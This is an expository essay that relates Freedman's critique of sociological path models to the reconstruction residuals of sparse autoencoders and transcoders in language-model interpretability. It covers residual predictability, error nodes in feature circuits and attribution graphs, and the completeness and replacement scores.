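David Freedman's objection to path models was about more than fit. His 1987 paper criticised the tradition that Blau and Duncan founded, but the model he examined in detail was a later one by Keith Hope (1984). Hope compared Scotland with the United States, using a diagram in which IQ and father's occupation affect a son's education, and all three affect the son's occupation. The Scottish data came from nearly 600 boys followed from 1947 to 1964.

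Freedman found almost nothing to connect Hope's equations with the way boys get jobs. Hope justified them in a few sentences that named cleverness, character and class as the important inputs, but then left out character for lack of comparable data. Hope stated this omission openly, but character was still part of the disturbance. The measure of Scottish schooling also partly measured the pupils, because it depended on whether they had completed their course.

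The results depended on such choices. In an earlier version that included personality and qualifications, the direct effect of education on occupation was 0.23 instead of 0.47. Some of that drop may be harmless, since qualifications are plausibly a step between education and occupation. Personality is more of a concern because it could affect both.

For comparison, Freedman described how Gauss used least squares to find the lost asteroid Ceres. Gauss took the equations from Newtonian mechanics, studied the measurement errors carefully, and predicted a position that astronomers confirmed. The major economic models, by contrast, forecast poorly unless their builders revised the equations often and re-estimated the intercepts by judgement, and even then they did no better than forecasters who used no model.

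Freedman did accept one of the descriptive findings. In both countries, about 70% of the variation in occupational status remained among men with the same IQ, education and father's occupation. Freedman considered this valuable evidence that neither society was rigidly stratified, and a similar insight was central to Blau and Duncan's study. The size of the unexplained variation was therefore more trustworthy than the causal interpretation of the arrows.

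The journal printed the replies to Freedman's critique in the same issue. *Structural Modeling and the Scientific Method* (Bentler, 1987) commented on the critique. *Response to Freedman's Critique of Path Analysis* (Muthen, 1987) proposed better methodological training to improve credibility. *Casual Models Do Not Support Scientific Conclusions* (Rogosa, 1987) supported Freedman.

Judea Pearl (2015), in *David Freedman, Statistics, and Structural Equation Models*, judged that the field's researchers could not defend it at the time because they were as confused about the equations as the statisticians were. They lacked a clear account of intervention, as one of Freedman's arguments shows. To find the direct effect of a father's occupation, the analyst imagines raising it while holding the son's education fixed. Freedman called this self-contradictory because, under the equation for education,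 raising the father's occupation also raises the son's education unless the disturbance in that equation falls by the right amount. Pearl's later theory removes the contradiction by having the intervention that fixes education replace the equation for education, so the disturbance does not have to change.

Pearl dates Freedman's acceptance of causal models to about 1994, but Freedman (1997), in *From Association to Causation via Regression*, concluded that the effort to derive causes from regressions "has not been successful". These positions are compatible, because Freedman could accept Pearl's explanation of what a structural equation means and still want reasons to believe that a particular equation is true. Freedman's later review, *Linear Statistical Models for Causation*, uses hypothetical experiments to state the causal and statistical assumptions explicitly.

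Researchers continued to claim too much even after the definitions improved. Breckler (1990) found that authors often drew misleading conclusions because they failed to recognise the method's problems. In *The Not-So-Quiet Revolution*, Robinson and Levin (2010) cited evidence that educational psychologists were still drawing unjustified causal conclusions from models of correlational data.

### Which disclosures exposed errors

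The audit by McDonald and Ho shows which items authors actually published before the APA checklist existed.

| Disclosure | Studies out of 41 |
|---|---|
| Chi-square for the whole model | 41 |
| Correlations or covariances of the observed variables | 19 |
| Separate chi-square for the measurement model | 14 |
| All parameters, including error variances | 12 |
| Complete path diagram | 10 |
| Any standard errors | 5 |
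| Recognition that equivalent models exist | 4 |
| Explicit discussion of the variance explained | 2 |
| Residual covariances | 0 |
| Reasons for including or omitting correlated disturbances | 0 |

Reporting the overall chi-square had become a formality. The chi-square was significant in 36 of the studies, and every author also reported at least one index of approximate fit.

The separate chi-square for the measurement model was far more informative. The chi-squares of the measurement model and the path model add up to the total, so for the 14 studies that reported both the total and the measurement model's share, McDonald and Ho could subtract to test the causal arrows alone. In one study of 461 people, the whole model had a chi-square of 124.8 on 106 degrees of freedom and an excellent RMSEA of 0.020. But the path model accounted for 97.1 of that chi-square with only 9 of the degrees of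 freedom, and its own RMSEA was 0.146, a poor fit that the well-fitting measurement model had masked in the overall result.

Nine of the 14 path models had an RMSEA above 0.08, but in six of those nine, the whole model's RMSEA was below 0.08. RMSEA is imprecise when a model has few degrees of freedom and a small sample, but the chi-square test also rejected all nine path models at p < 0.001. McDonald and Ho tentatively concluded that the causal part of most of these models may fit unacceptably, contrary to the published conclusions.

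Residual covariances can locate an error more precisely, although no author in the audit reported any. In an example from McDonald and Ho with five variables, and therefore ten pairs, eight of the residuals are exactly zero. The other two, 0.097 and −0.084, are both for pairs of variables with no arrow between them. The SRMR would be about 0.03, which passes every cut-off mentioned here.

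## Does a reconstruction residual behave like an error term?

A trained neural network has no disturbances of its own. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as a set of structural equations:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂).

X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are activations, and Y is the output. None of the equations contains a disturbance, so each activation has one value for a given input and intervention. Only the choice of input is random. An error term appears only when a researcher replaces an activation with a sum of features.

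Researchers can experiment directly on this error, for example by scaling it up or training a second dictionary on it, but sociologists cannot experiment on a disturbance in this way. The table matches concepts from the two fields and shows where each match fails.

| Path models | Neural networks | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Reconstruction residual | Nobody observes the disturbance, and its causes lie outside the model. The residual is known exactly and comes from the same input as the features. |
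| Measurement error | Error in a feature's strength | Researchers record activations exactly. The error arises in the dictionary. |
| Exogeneity | Residual uncorrelated with the features | Social scientists have to assume it. Interpretability researchers can check it. |
| Omitted variable | Feature missing from the dictionary | A sociologist must collect new data. A larger dictionary may find the feature in the activations already recorded. |
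| Correlated disturbances | Related residuals at different layers or tokens | The causes of the correlation lie inside the network, where researchers can intervene on them. |

The same input always produces the same reconstruction residual, whereas path models assume that error terms are random draws. A residual could still resemble noise in two ways. Its direction might be unrelated to the directions that later layers use, and it might be unpredictable from the rest of the activation. Experiments can test both possibilities.

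### Does the residual act like random noise?

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested the effect of the residual's direction in GPT-2 small, an open 12-layer language model. For each token, Gurnee replaced the activation x either with its reconstruction x̂ or with a random point as far from x as x̂ is. If residuals were like noise, both replacements would change the model's next-token predictions by about the same amount. Gurnee measured the change with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

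Over 2 million tokens, reconstructions in the residual stream changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random points did, depending on the layer. For attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. Shrinkage of the features did not explain the gap. Errors that build up over a passage did not explain it either, since the gap was still more than twofold when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. The effect varied widely from token to token, with many reconstructions changing the predictions about as much as a random point did and many others changing them far more.

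In the online discussion of the result, several readers attributed the gap to the use of random noise as the comparison. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 entries, and in a space that large a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. Its typical component along that direction is 1/√768 of its length, or about 4%. If later layers respond only to large enough values along certain directions, random noise will hardly affect them. An error in the strengths of a few features, by contrast, lies entirely along those features' directions. On this argument, the gap could even be a sign that the SAE had found the directions the model uses. Gurnee replied that reconstructions should then nearly always do more damage than random points, which did not fit the wide variation in the results.

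One reader tried to replicate Gurnee's result on the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M. For the attention output of GPT-2's first layer, random noise changed the predictions more than the SAE did, the reverse of what Gurnee found. But this test held constant the angle between the vectors instead of the distance, and its SAE distorted the predictions more than Gurnee's had. The reader thought that both results were probably correct and that this layer was unusually sensitive to noise.

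Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the experiment with a better baseline. They confirmed the gap for random directions, then moved x along the difference between two other activations, either real or randomly generated with realistic means and covariances. This difference isn't specific to the current input, but it lies in directions along which activations ordinarily vary. Its average effect was generally closer to the SAE residual's, and nearly the same at layer 6. The match varied considerably between layers, so the choice of baseline explains much of the gap but perhaps not all of it.

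The residual therefore affects the model about as much as an ordinary difference between activations of the same length, so it is not harmless noise. At most layers it is not unusually damaging either. The size of its effect is still a reason to take it seriously, because an equal amount of the content that features explain would have a similar effect.

The residual's effect also depends on the dictionary's training. Lee and Heimersheim tested end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. These SAEs typically leave a large residual that has little effect. When they artificially lengthened the residual, the effect stayed small up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. A long residual can thus have fairly little effect if training has kept it away from whatever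 the model is sensitive to.

### Is the residual uncorrelated with the features?

Training an SAE automatically produces a condition much like exogeneity, the lack of correlation between the error term and the predictors that social scientists have to assume. With the feature strengths fixed, finding the decoder that minimises the squared residual is an ordinary regression of the activation on those strengths. As in a path model, least squares makes the residual uncorrelated with every feature strength on the training data. Real SAEs come close to this if they penalise the number of active features. A penalty on feature strength shrinks the strengths, so the residual remains correlated with them.

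In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) measured one consequence by calculating the single scaling factor that brings x̂ as close as possible to x. It was close to 1 for their own SAEs and for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. A factor of exactly 1 means that the product x̂ · ε averages zero, so the residual is on average perpendicular to the reconstruction.

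That result is compatible with the finding in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, which looks like shrinkage. A perpendicular residual has this effect. If it accounts for 19% of the squared length of x, the reconstruction accounts for the other 81%, and its length is √0.81, or 90%, of the original.

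A residual that the fitting method makes uncorrelated with the features may still depend on them, as Freedman's example of y = x² showed. The zero correlation is also no evidence that the dictionary is complete. Similarly, *Measurement Error and Nonlinear Confounding* (2026) shows that a linear structural equation model can fit the population covariances perfectly while a nonlinear omitted cause biases its main coefficient.

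Even the zero correlation holds only for text similar to the training data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derived conditions that the features and residuals of an optimal dictionary must satisfy, and checked them on SAEs for GPT-2 small trained on web text. The SAEs met the conditions on web text but increasingly failed them on less similar data. The clearest failures involving residuals were on computer code, where features that had tracked formatting or individual bytes in web text responded to whitespace, and the residual contained structure that a dictionary trained on code could have captured. A researcher who validates a dictionary on general text therefore cannot assume that the residual is equally well behaved when studying how the model handles code.

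### How predictable is the residual?

Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict the residual from the activation. They collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map from x to ε on 150,000 of these and tested it on the rest. The map typically explained about half of the residual's variance, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. A similar linear fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the residual's squared length.

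These results do not contradict the zero correlation, because the map uses x rather than the features, and x contains the residual. Suppose an activation has two unrelated coordinates, (a, c), and the dictionary has learned only the first. The residual is (0, c). It is uncorrelated with the learned feature, yet a linear map can recover it perfectly from the second coordinate of x. We would therefore expect high predictability if the SAE had missed whole directions.

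Some of the residual would be predictable from x even if it were pure noise. If that noise made up 20% of the variance of x in every direction, a linear map from x would still predict 20% of the residual's variance. A result near the bottom of the range may therefore mean little. A result of 50% or more is hard to explain unless the SAE is missing directions or its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is also that high.

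Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes and found that the larger ones mostly had their largest errors on the same tokens as the smaller ones. Multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error by a constant predicted much of the variation in a larger one's. A larger SAE trained on the same activations is therefore not an independent check on a smaller one, because their errors are correlated, like those of the repeated anomie measure in the alienation study.

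### Splitting the residual into three parts

Engels and colleagues used the linear map to divide what they call "dark matter", the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. Let l be the part of the residual that the map predicts and n the rest, so that

x = x̂ + l + n.

The part n is the nonlinear error, and its share of the variance of x is the nonlinear FVU. This share stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, at least in the middle layers. The total FVU fell, so the linearly predictable part must have shrunk. Engels and colleagues attributed the decline to features that only the larger SAEs had learned.

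To estimate how much of the linear part consists of such absent features, they fitted a curve to the total FVU at different dictionary sizes and extended it to find where it would level off. Take an SAE with a total FVU of 0.30 and a nonlinear FVU of 0.15, and suppose the curve levels off at 0.22 (these numbers are invented). The split is then:

- **Absent features:** 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08, which larger dictionaries should eventually capture.
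- **Linear error:** 0.22 − 0.15 = 0.07, which a linear map can predict but larger dictionaries would not remove.
- **Nonlinear error:** 0.15, which the linear map cannot predict.

Only the nonlinear part is measured directly. The split between the other two parts depends on extrapolating a curve beyond the largest SAE. In some layers outside the middle, the nonlinear part seemed to shrink somewhat as dictionaries grew, although there were few SAEs to compare.

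The method passed one test on artificial data and failed another. Engels and colleagues treated SAE reconstructions as true activations and added known amounts of noise to these activations or to the SAE's output. The estimates tracked the two kinds of noise closely, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. But when they built activations from random vectors instead of SAE features, the method gave varying estimates of nonlinear error even though they had added no noise. The split is therefore reliable only if the features a model uses are arranged much like those an SAE learns.

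The linear and nonlinear parts differ only slightly. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of one residual, its FVU was about 0.54 on the linear part and 0.59 on the nonlinear part. Features from the linear part scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. Adding either part back to the reconstruction reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part also affects the model's predictions.

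One attempt to reduce the nonlinear part kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best feature strengths on each input. This lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. A second attempt used linear maps from the outputs of SAEs on earlier components (the attention and MLP outputs and the previous layer's residual stream). These maps predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the whole residual, so some of the error that looks unexplained at one layer can be traced to features found in earlier components.

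The SAE's reconstruction predicted far more, about 50% of the nonlinear error, but Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading. Some of the association follows from the definitions. The linear fit makes n uncorrelated with x, and therefore with l. Since x = x̂ + l + n, the covariance of n with x̂ equals minus the variance of n. Any SAE with nonlinear error will show this correlation, whatever causes the error.

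### What larger and more specialised dictionaries recover

If the residual contains features that an SAE has not learned, a larger SAE should find some of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this with stitching, which moves features from one SAE into another. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 small. They then compared each feature in a larger SAE with the features in a smaller one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as novel if its best match was below 0.7.

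An earlier account of this work, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, reports that about 35% of a larger SAE's features are novel. In the pair it describes in detail, with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 of the larger SAE's features (43%) were novel. Adding these to the smaller SAE one at a time lowered its reconstruction error in 628 cases, and adding all of them lowered it by almost 10%. One novel feature responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest matches in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3, and on text where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose twice as much as the larger one's. The smaller SAE's residual therefore contained signals that a larger dictionary could represent as features.

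The other 879 features resembled ones that the smaller SAE already had. When added one at a time, 598 of them raised the error, because the stitched SAE then represented the same information twice. Their main benefit is sparsity. A small SAE might represent a blue square with one feature for "blue" and another for "square", whereas a large one can have a single feature for "blue square". With three colours and three shapes, the large SAE needs nine features instead of six, but only one is active at a time.

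To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into components that included scientists, famous people and Germany, and its 2,304 components accounted for 55% of the variance of the directions. A larger dictionary therefore contains some features that a smaller one missed and some that combine features the smaller one already had, so the number of new features alone does not show how much of the residual has been explained.

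Reconstruction also improves more slowly as dictionaries grow. Between the smallest and largest SAEs for GPT-2 small, the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, but the last doubling in size lowered it only from 1.21 to 1.14. Even very large dictionaries have gaps. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 34-million-feature SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

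Instead of enlarging an SAE's dictionary, researchers can train it on a narrower subject. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. At the same sparsity, these SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's, and a linear map could predict less of their residual. This supports the idea that general-purpose SAEs leave out real features because of their limited capacity. But the comparison favours the medical SAEs, since Gemma Scope's training text covered many subjects.

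The effect on nonlinear error is less clear. O'Neill and colleagues describe the nonlinear remainder as smaller, but report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs. That measure is a share of the activation's total variance, so a higher value should mean more nonlinear error. Specialised training seems to have captured missing linear features without removing the nonlinear error.

### Missing features or artefacts of the dictionary?

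A reconstruction residual contains rough counterparts of both the disturbance and measurement error in a path model. Missing features resemble omitted causes, and a larger or more specialised dictionary can recover them. Other parts of the residual are artefacts of the way the dictionary works.

The training objective affects which concepts end up in the residual. Dorrell gives the example of a dictionary with a feature for "dog" and none for "labrador". Since every labrador is a dog, "labrador" is active only when "dog" is. An optimal dictionary must merge the "labrador" direction into the "dog" feature rather than leave it in the residual, even if the network represents the two concepts in perpendicular directions. But a concept that varies widely while the dictionary's features are inactive can stay in the residual, and a stronger sparsity penalty lets more concepts stay there. The contents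 of the residual therefore depend partly on which concepts occur together in the training text.

Sparsity also limits how much any dictionary can capture of a signal spread over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves this for an SAE that has perpendicular features and keeps only the K strongest. If a signal is spread evenly over k directions, the SAE recovers at most about K log k / k of it, a share that approaches zero as k grows. For example, if a signal has independent, normally distributed components in 2,000 directions, the 50 largest contain about 17% of its variance on average, and with 4,000 directions about 10%. A larger dictionary with overlapping features would do somewhat better, but the limit on active features would still leave much of the signal in the residual.

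A threshold can turn a missed linear signal into nonlinear error. Suppose that the strength a of a single feature is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and that the SAE has learned the right direction but outputs zero for strengths below 2. The residual is 1 when a is 1, and 0 otherwise. The best linear prediction from a explains only 7% of the residual's variance, so nearly all of the residual would count as nonlinear error, although the network represents the feature along a single direction.

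Engels and colleagues suspect that most of the nonlinear part consists of errors of this general kind, which the SAE introduces while approximating features it has learned. The nonlinear part shrank when more features could be active at once, which fits this suspicion. But it hardly changed when they replaced the encoder with a better search, so poor estimates of feature strength cannot be the whole explanation. The search had the same limit on active features, and that limit may be the real cause.

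SAEs trained on the same data can also learn substantially different features when only their random starting values differ, according to a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that O'Neill and colleagues cite. The research group EleutherAI notes that this may depend on the SAE's design, since earlier work found that SAEs with a penalty on feature strength were quite stable. Even a residual of zero would not show which features are right, because *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many SAEs can reconstruct some simple data perfectly.

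The case for missing features is strongest for the linear part of the residual. Larger SAEs recover some of it, medical SAEs recover more within medicine, and individual examples such as "make sure" are easy to interpret. But the linear part can also include dense signals that no short list of features would capture, so its size can't be used to estimate how many concepts are missing. The nonlinear part is more likely to be an artefact of the dictionary, though the experiments do not rule out nonlinear representations in the network itself.

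Calling part of a residual an artefact explains why the dictionary missed it, but the model may still use that part. In the threshold example, a later layer could respond to a strength of 1 that the SAE had discarded. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that GPT-2's output changes little when researchers move a real activation a short distance. Artificial activations assembled from SAE features lack this stability, even when their statistics are realistic. So a list of active features omits something about real activations that affects how the model responds to them.

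## How much of a traced mechanism runs through error nodes?

A mechanistic claim usually spans many layers and tokens, and the dictionary leaves a reconstruction residual at each of them. Researchers present such a claim as a circuit, a diagram in which features are nodes and arrows show how one node affects another. The diagram also includes the residuals, as error nodes. The circuit may be a fair summary of the computation if most of the influence on the model's answer passes through features, but if most of it passes through error nodes, the labelled features could play only a minor part.

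### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues trace a behaviour by comparing pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They also choose a metric m that measures the behaviour. Here m is the log probability of "have" minus that of "has", so it rises as the model leans towards the plural verb. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on both inputs. Use SAEs to split the activations at every attention output, MLP output and layer of the residual stream into features and a residual. Each feature at each token is a node, and so is each residual.
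2. Estimate each node's indirect effect, which is the change in m on "The teacher" when that node alone takes its value from "The teachers".
3. Average the effects over many pairs and keep the nodes whose average effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold.
4. Estimate the effects of the remaining nodes on one another and keep the strongest as arrows.

Rerunning the model for every node would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how fast m changes as a node's value changes. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient by the difference between the node's values on the two inputs. For an error node, this is a dot product over the entries of the residual. If the gradient is (2, −1, 0) and the residual changes by (0.3, −0.1, 0.7), the estimated effect is 0.6 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.7. The third entry changes most but contributes nothing because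 m does not depend on it.

An error node that passes the threshold becomes part of the circuit just as a feature does, with arrows in and out, but it has no label.

To find out how much of the behaviour a circuit C accounts for, the researchers replace every node outside it with that node's average over the dataset. The circuit faithfulness score is then

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every node takes its average value. If m averages 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for C, the score is 0.75.

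Feature circuits needed about 100 nodes to explain half the performance in Pythia-70M and about 500 in Gemma 2 2B, while circuits made of neurons needed around 1,500 and 50,000. But the comparison favours the feature circuits, since one error node contains as many numbers as an entire activation. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score that any circuit could reach. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage.

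They also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping everything outside it. Ablating a few of the circuit's features eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error node intact. So the features were necessary for the behaviour, but they could not fully reproduce it without the residual-stream errors.

Circuits small enough for a person to label explain much less. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", the researchers labelled a circuit of 86 nodes in Pythia and one of 223 nodes in Gemma. Both circuits have a clear interpretation, in which some features detect whether the subject is plural, others detect where the clause ends, and together they promote the matching verb. But each circuit has a score of only 0.21, so about four fifths of the performance depends on nodes outside it.

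### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues explain a single prediction on a single prompt. Their dictionary is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A feature in a plain transcoder helps to predict the MLP output of its own layer only, whereas a CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

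ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)a(1) + D(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ).

Here a(k) contains the strengths of the features at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) contains the vectors that those features write to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens circuits because many layers of a model repeat or amplify the same signal. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", plain transcoders produced a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced them all with features at layer 1.

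The largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, and leaves a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku leaves 21.7%, with 30 million features and 235 active. Errors of this size compound from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct for them by building a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt:

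1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record the MLP outputs, the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its activations.
2. Put the CLT in place of the MLPs, and freeze the attention patterns and scaling factors at their recorded values.
3. At each layer and token, add a constant equal to the recorded MLP output minus the CLT's prediction. This constant is the error node.

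On that prompt, every activation and output now matches the original model's exactly. Subtraction guarantees this match, as it does with an SAE's residual, so the match is not evidence that the dictionary is accurate.

Freezing also makes the arrows simple to compute. An arrow's weight is the strength of the source feature times a fixed number that depends on the learned weights and the frozen attention. The weights of all arrows into a feature add up to its total input before the activation threshold. The resulting attribution graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes, and the output logits, which are the model's scores for candidate next tokens before conversion to probabilities.

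### An omitted step drawn as an outside cause

Error nodes in an attribution graph have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, and Ameisen and colleagues write that they "pop out of nowhere". The true residual at a layer depends on the MLP's input, and therefore on the prompt and everything computed from it so far. But the CLT has no linear description of that dependence, so the local replacement model holds the residual constant.

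A path diagram also draws a disturbance as an arrow from outside the model. This may be correct for the unmeasured causes in a sociologist's study, but it is always wrong for a neural network's residuals.

The mistake matters most when the dictionary lacks a feature for an intermediate step. Suppose x = 1, the intermediate step is m = 2x, and y = 0.5x + m, so y is 2.5. Blau and Duncan regarded leaving out such a step as harmless because a regression of y on x alone still gives the correct total effect, 2.5. The arrows in an attribution graph, however, come from the network's weights and do not adjust when a step is missing. If no feature represents m, the graph has an arrow of 0.5 from x and an arrow of 2 from an error node. A reader would conclude that x supplies a fifth of y, although x supplies all of it.

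In the Dallas example, a dictionary without Texas features would produce a graph with a strong arrow from an error node to "Austin" and only the weaker shortcut from Dallas. The model would still use Texas as an intermediate step, but nothing in the graph would connect that step to the prompt.

Error nodes at neighbouring layers may also contain the same missing signal as it travels along the residual stream, but in the graph they are separate, unlinked sources. A path analyst would have to draw curved arrows between such disturbances or defend leaving them out. Sparse feature circuits partly avoid this problem because they include arrows into error nodes and from one error node to another.

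### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues measure the role of error nodes with two scores. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give exact formulas for both in *Cross-Layer TopK*. Both calculations start by taking the absolute value of each arrow's weight and dividing it by the sum of the absolute weights entering the same node, so that the resulting shares add up to 1. The influence of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the logit is the sum of the influences of all paths from that node to the logit.

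The replacement score is the total influence of the embeddings on the logit. Every path starts at an embedding or an error node, so the score is the share of influence that travels from prompt to prediction through features alone.

The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of input that does not come directly from error nodes, taken over every feature and the logit itself. Each node's share is weighted by that node's influence on the logit, and the logit has a weight of 1.

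Take a graph with one feature, A. The logit receives 0.8 of its input from A and 0.2 from an error node. A receives 0.7 of its input from the prompt and 0.3 from another error node. Then

replacement = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56,

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.8) = 1.36 / 1.8 ≈ 0.76.

Of the 0.44 missing from the replacement score, 0.2 reaches the logit directly from an error node and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 reaches it through A. Because A is a labelled feature, a reader who looked only at the last arrow would count that 0.24 as explained.

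The gap between the completeness and replacement scores widens as the circuit gets longer. If every node in a five-step chain gets 90% of its input from the node before it and 10% from error, completeness is 0.9 but replacement is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A claim about the whole route from prompt to answer therefore requires a high replacement score, while a claim that one feature drives another requires only that a high share of the second feature's input come from the first.

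Neither score measures how much of the behaviour would remain without the error nodes. Suppose a logit receives +5 from a feature, +2 from one error node and −2 from another. The errors cancel, so removing both would leave the logit unchanged, yet they make up 44% (4/9) of the influence. The scores also count the whole residual, including any part that would be the same on every prompt. The indirect effect in a sparse feature circuit counts only what differs between two inputs, so a large constant residual would have no indirect effect.

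### Scores in practice

Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 10 million features. The replacement score means that 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. Plain transcoders with the same total number of features score 0.78 and 0.37. These figures accompany graphs for a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", so they may not be averages.

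The two dictionaries have similar completeness scores but very different replacement scores, probably because their path lengths differ. Ameisen and colleagues give an average path length of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for plain transcoders. If every step kept a share equal to the completeness score, the replacement scores would be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the reported values. This check is rough because the path lengths come from graphs for a different prompt, but it suggests that the CLT's advantage comes mainly from having fewer steps where error can enter, and only slightly from explaining each step better.

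Two groups published further scores in 2026. Zhuo and colleagues trained four CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and scored them on the same 100 prompts. The CLTs differ in how they limit the number of active features. *CLT-Forge*, by Draye, Palit and colleagues, gives approximate scores for two smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

| Cross-layer transcoder | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Replacement | Completeness |
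|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model (Ameisen and colleagues) | 88 | 11.5% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 8B, one limit across all layers (Zhuo and colleagues) | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Qwen3 8B, same limit in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3 8B, limit shared across a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3 8B, penalty instead of a fixed limit | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
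| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B (Draye and colleagues) | Not stated | 20–30% | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |

Reconstruction error does not reliably predict these scores. Among the four Qwen dictionaries, the one with the largest error has the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active features, which provide more routes that avoid error nodes. An average error can also hide large differences between layers. With the same limit in each layer, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was under 4% in the last layer but above 40% in layers 15 to 19.

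The results in the table depend partly on the model's depth and the choice of prompts, so they do not show that circuits in GPT-2 are better understood than circuits in Anthropic's model. A shallower model has fewer layers at which error can enter. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts on which Qwen correctly predicted a fairly rare word that had not appeared earlier in the prompt, with a probability below about 82%. Draye and colleagues illustrate their library with 'The opposite of "large" is', a much easier prediction, with a replacement score of 0.77. At the other extreme, almost every node on the words of one disguised harmful request to Claude 3.5 Haiku was an error node.

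The scores also depend on what counts as a feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out that a graph built from all of a model's own MLP neurons would have a replacement score of 1.0 and no errors, but far too many nodes to interpret. When they kept only the most active neurons, at practical levels of sparsity, the graphs had lower replacement scores than Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, though not lower than some other transcoders. Yet with a small trained linear correction to their output, the neurons reproduced the original model's predictions better than transcoders did. A dictionary can therefore have a higher replacement score and still be a worse substitute for the MLPs.

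The fairest comparisons hold the model, the prompts and the number of active features constant. In the table, only the two Qwen dictionaries with 360 active features can be compared this way. Sharing the limit across layers raised replacement from 0.577 to 0.617, a modest gain for which Zhuo and colleagues give no standard error.

### What the scores leave out

An unpruned attribution graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so researchers keep only the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the logit. Ameisen and colleagues then count the removed nodes as error, because a reader of the pruned graph cannot see what they did. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the completeness score falls quickly as the graph shrinks:

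| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

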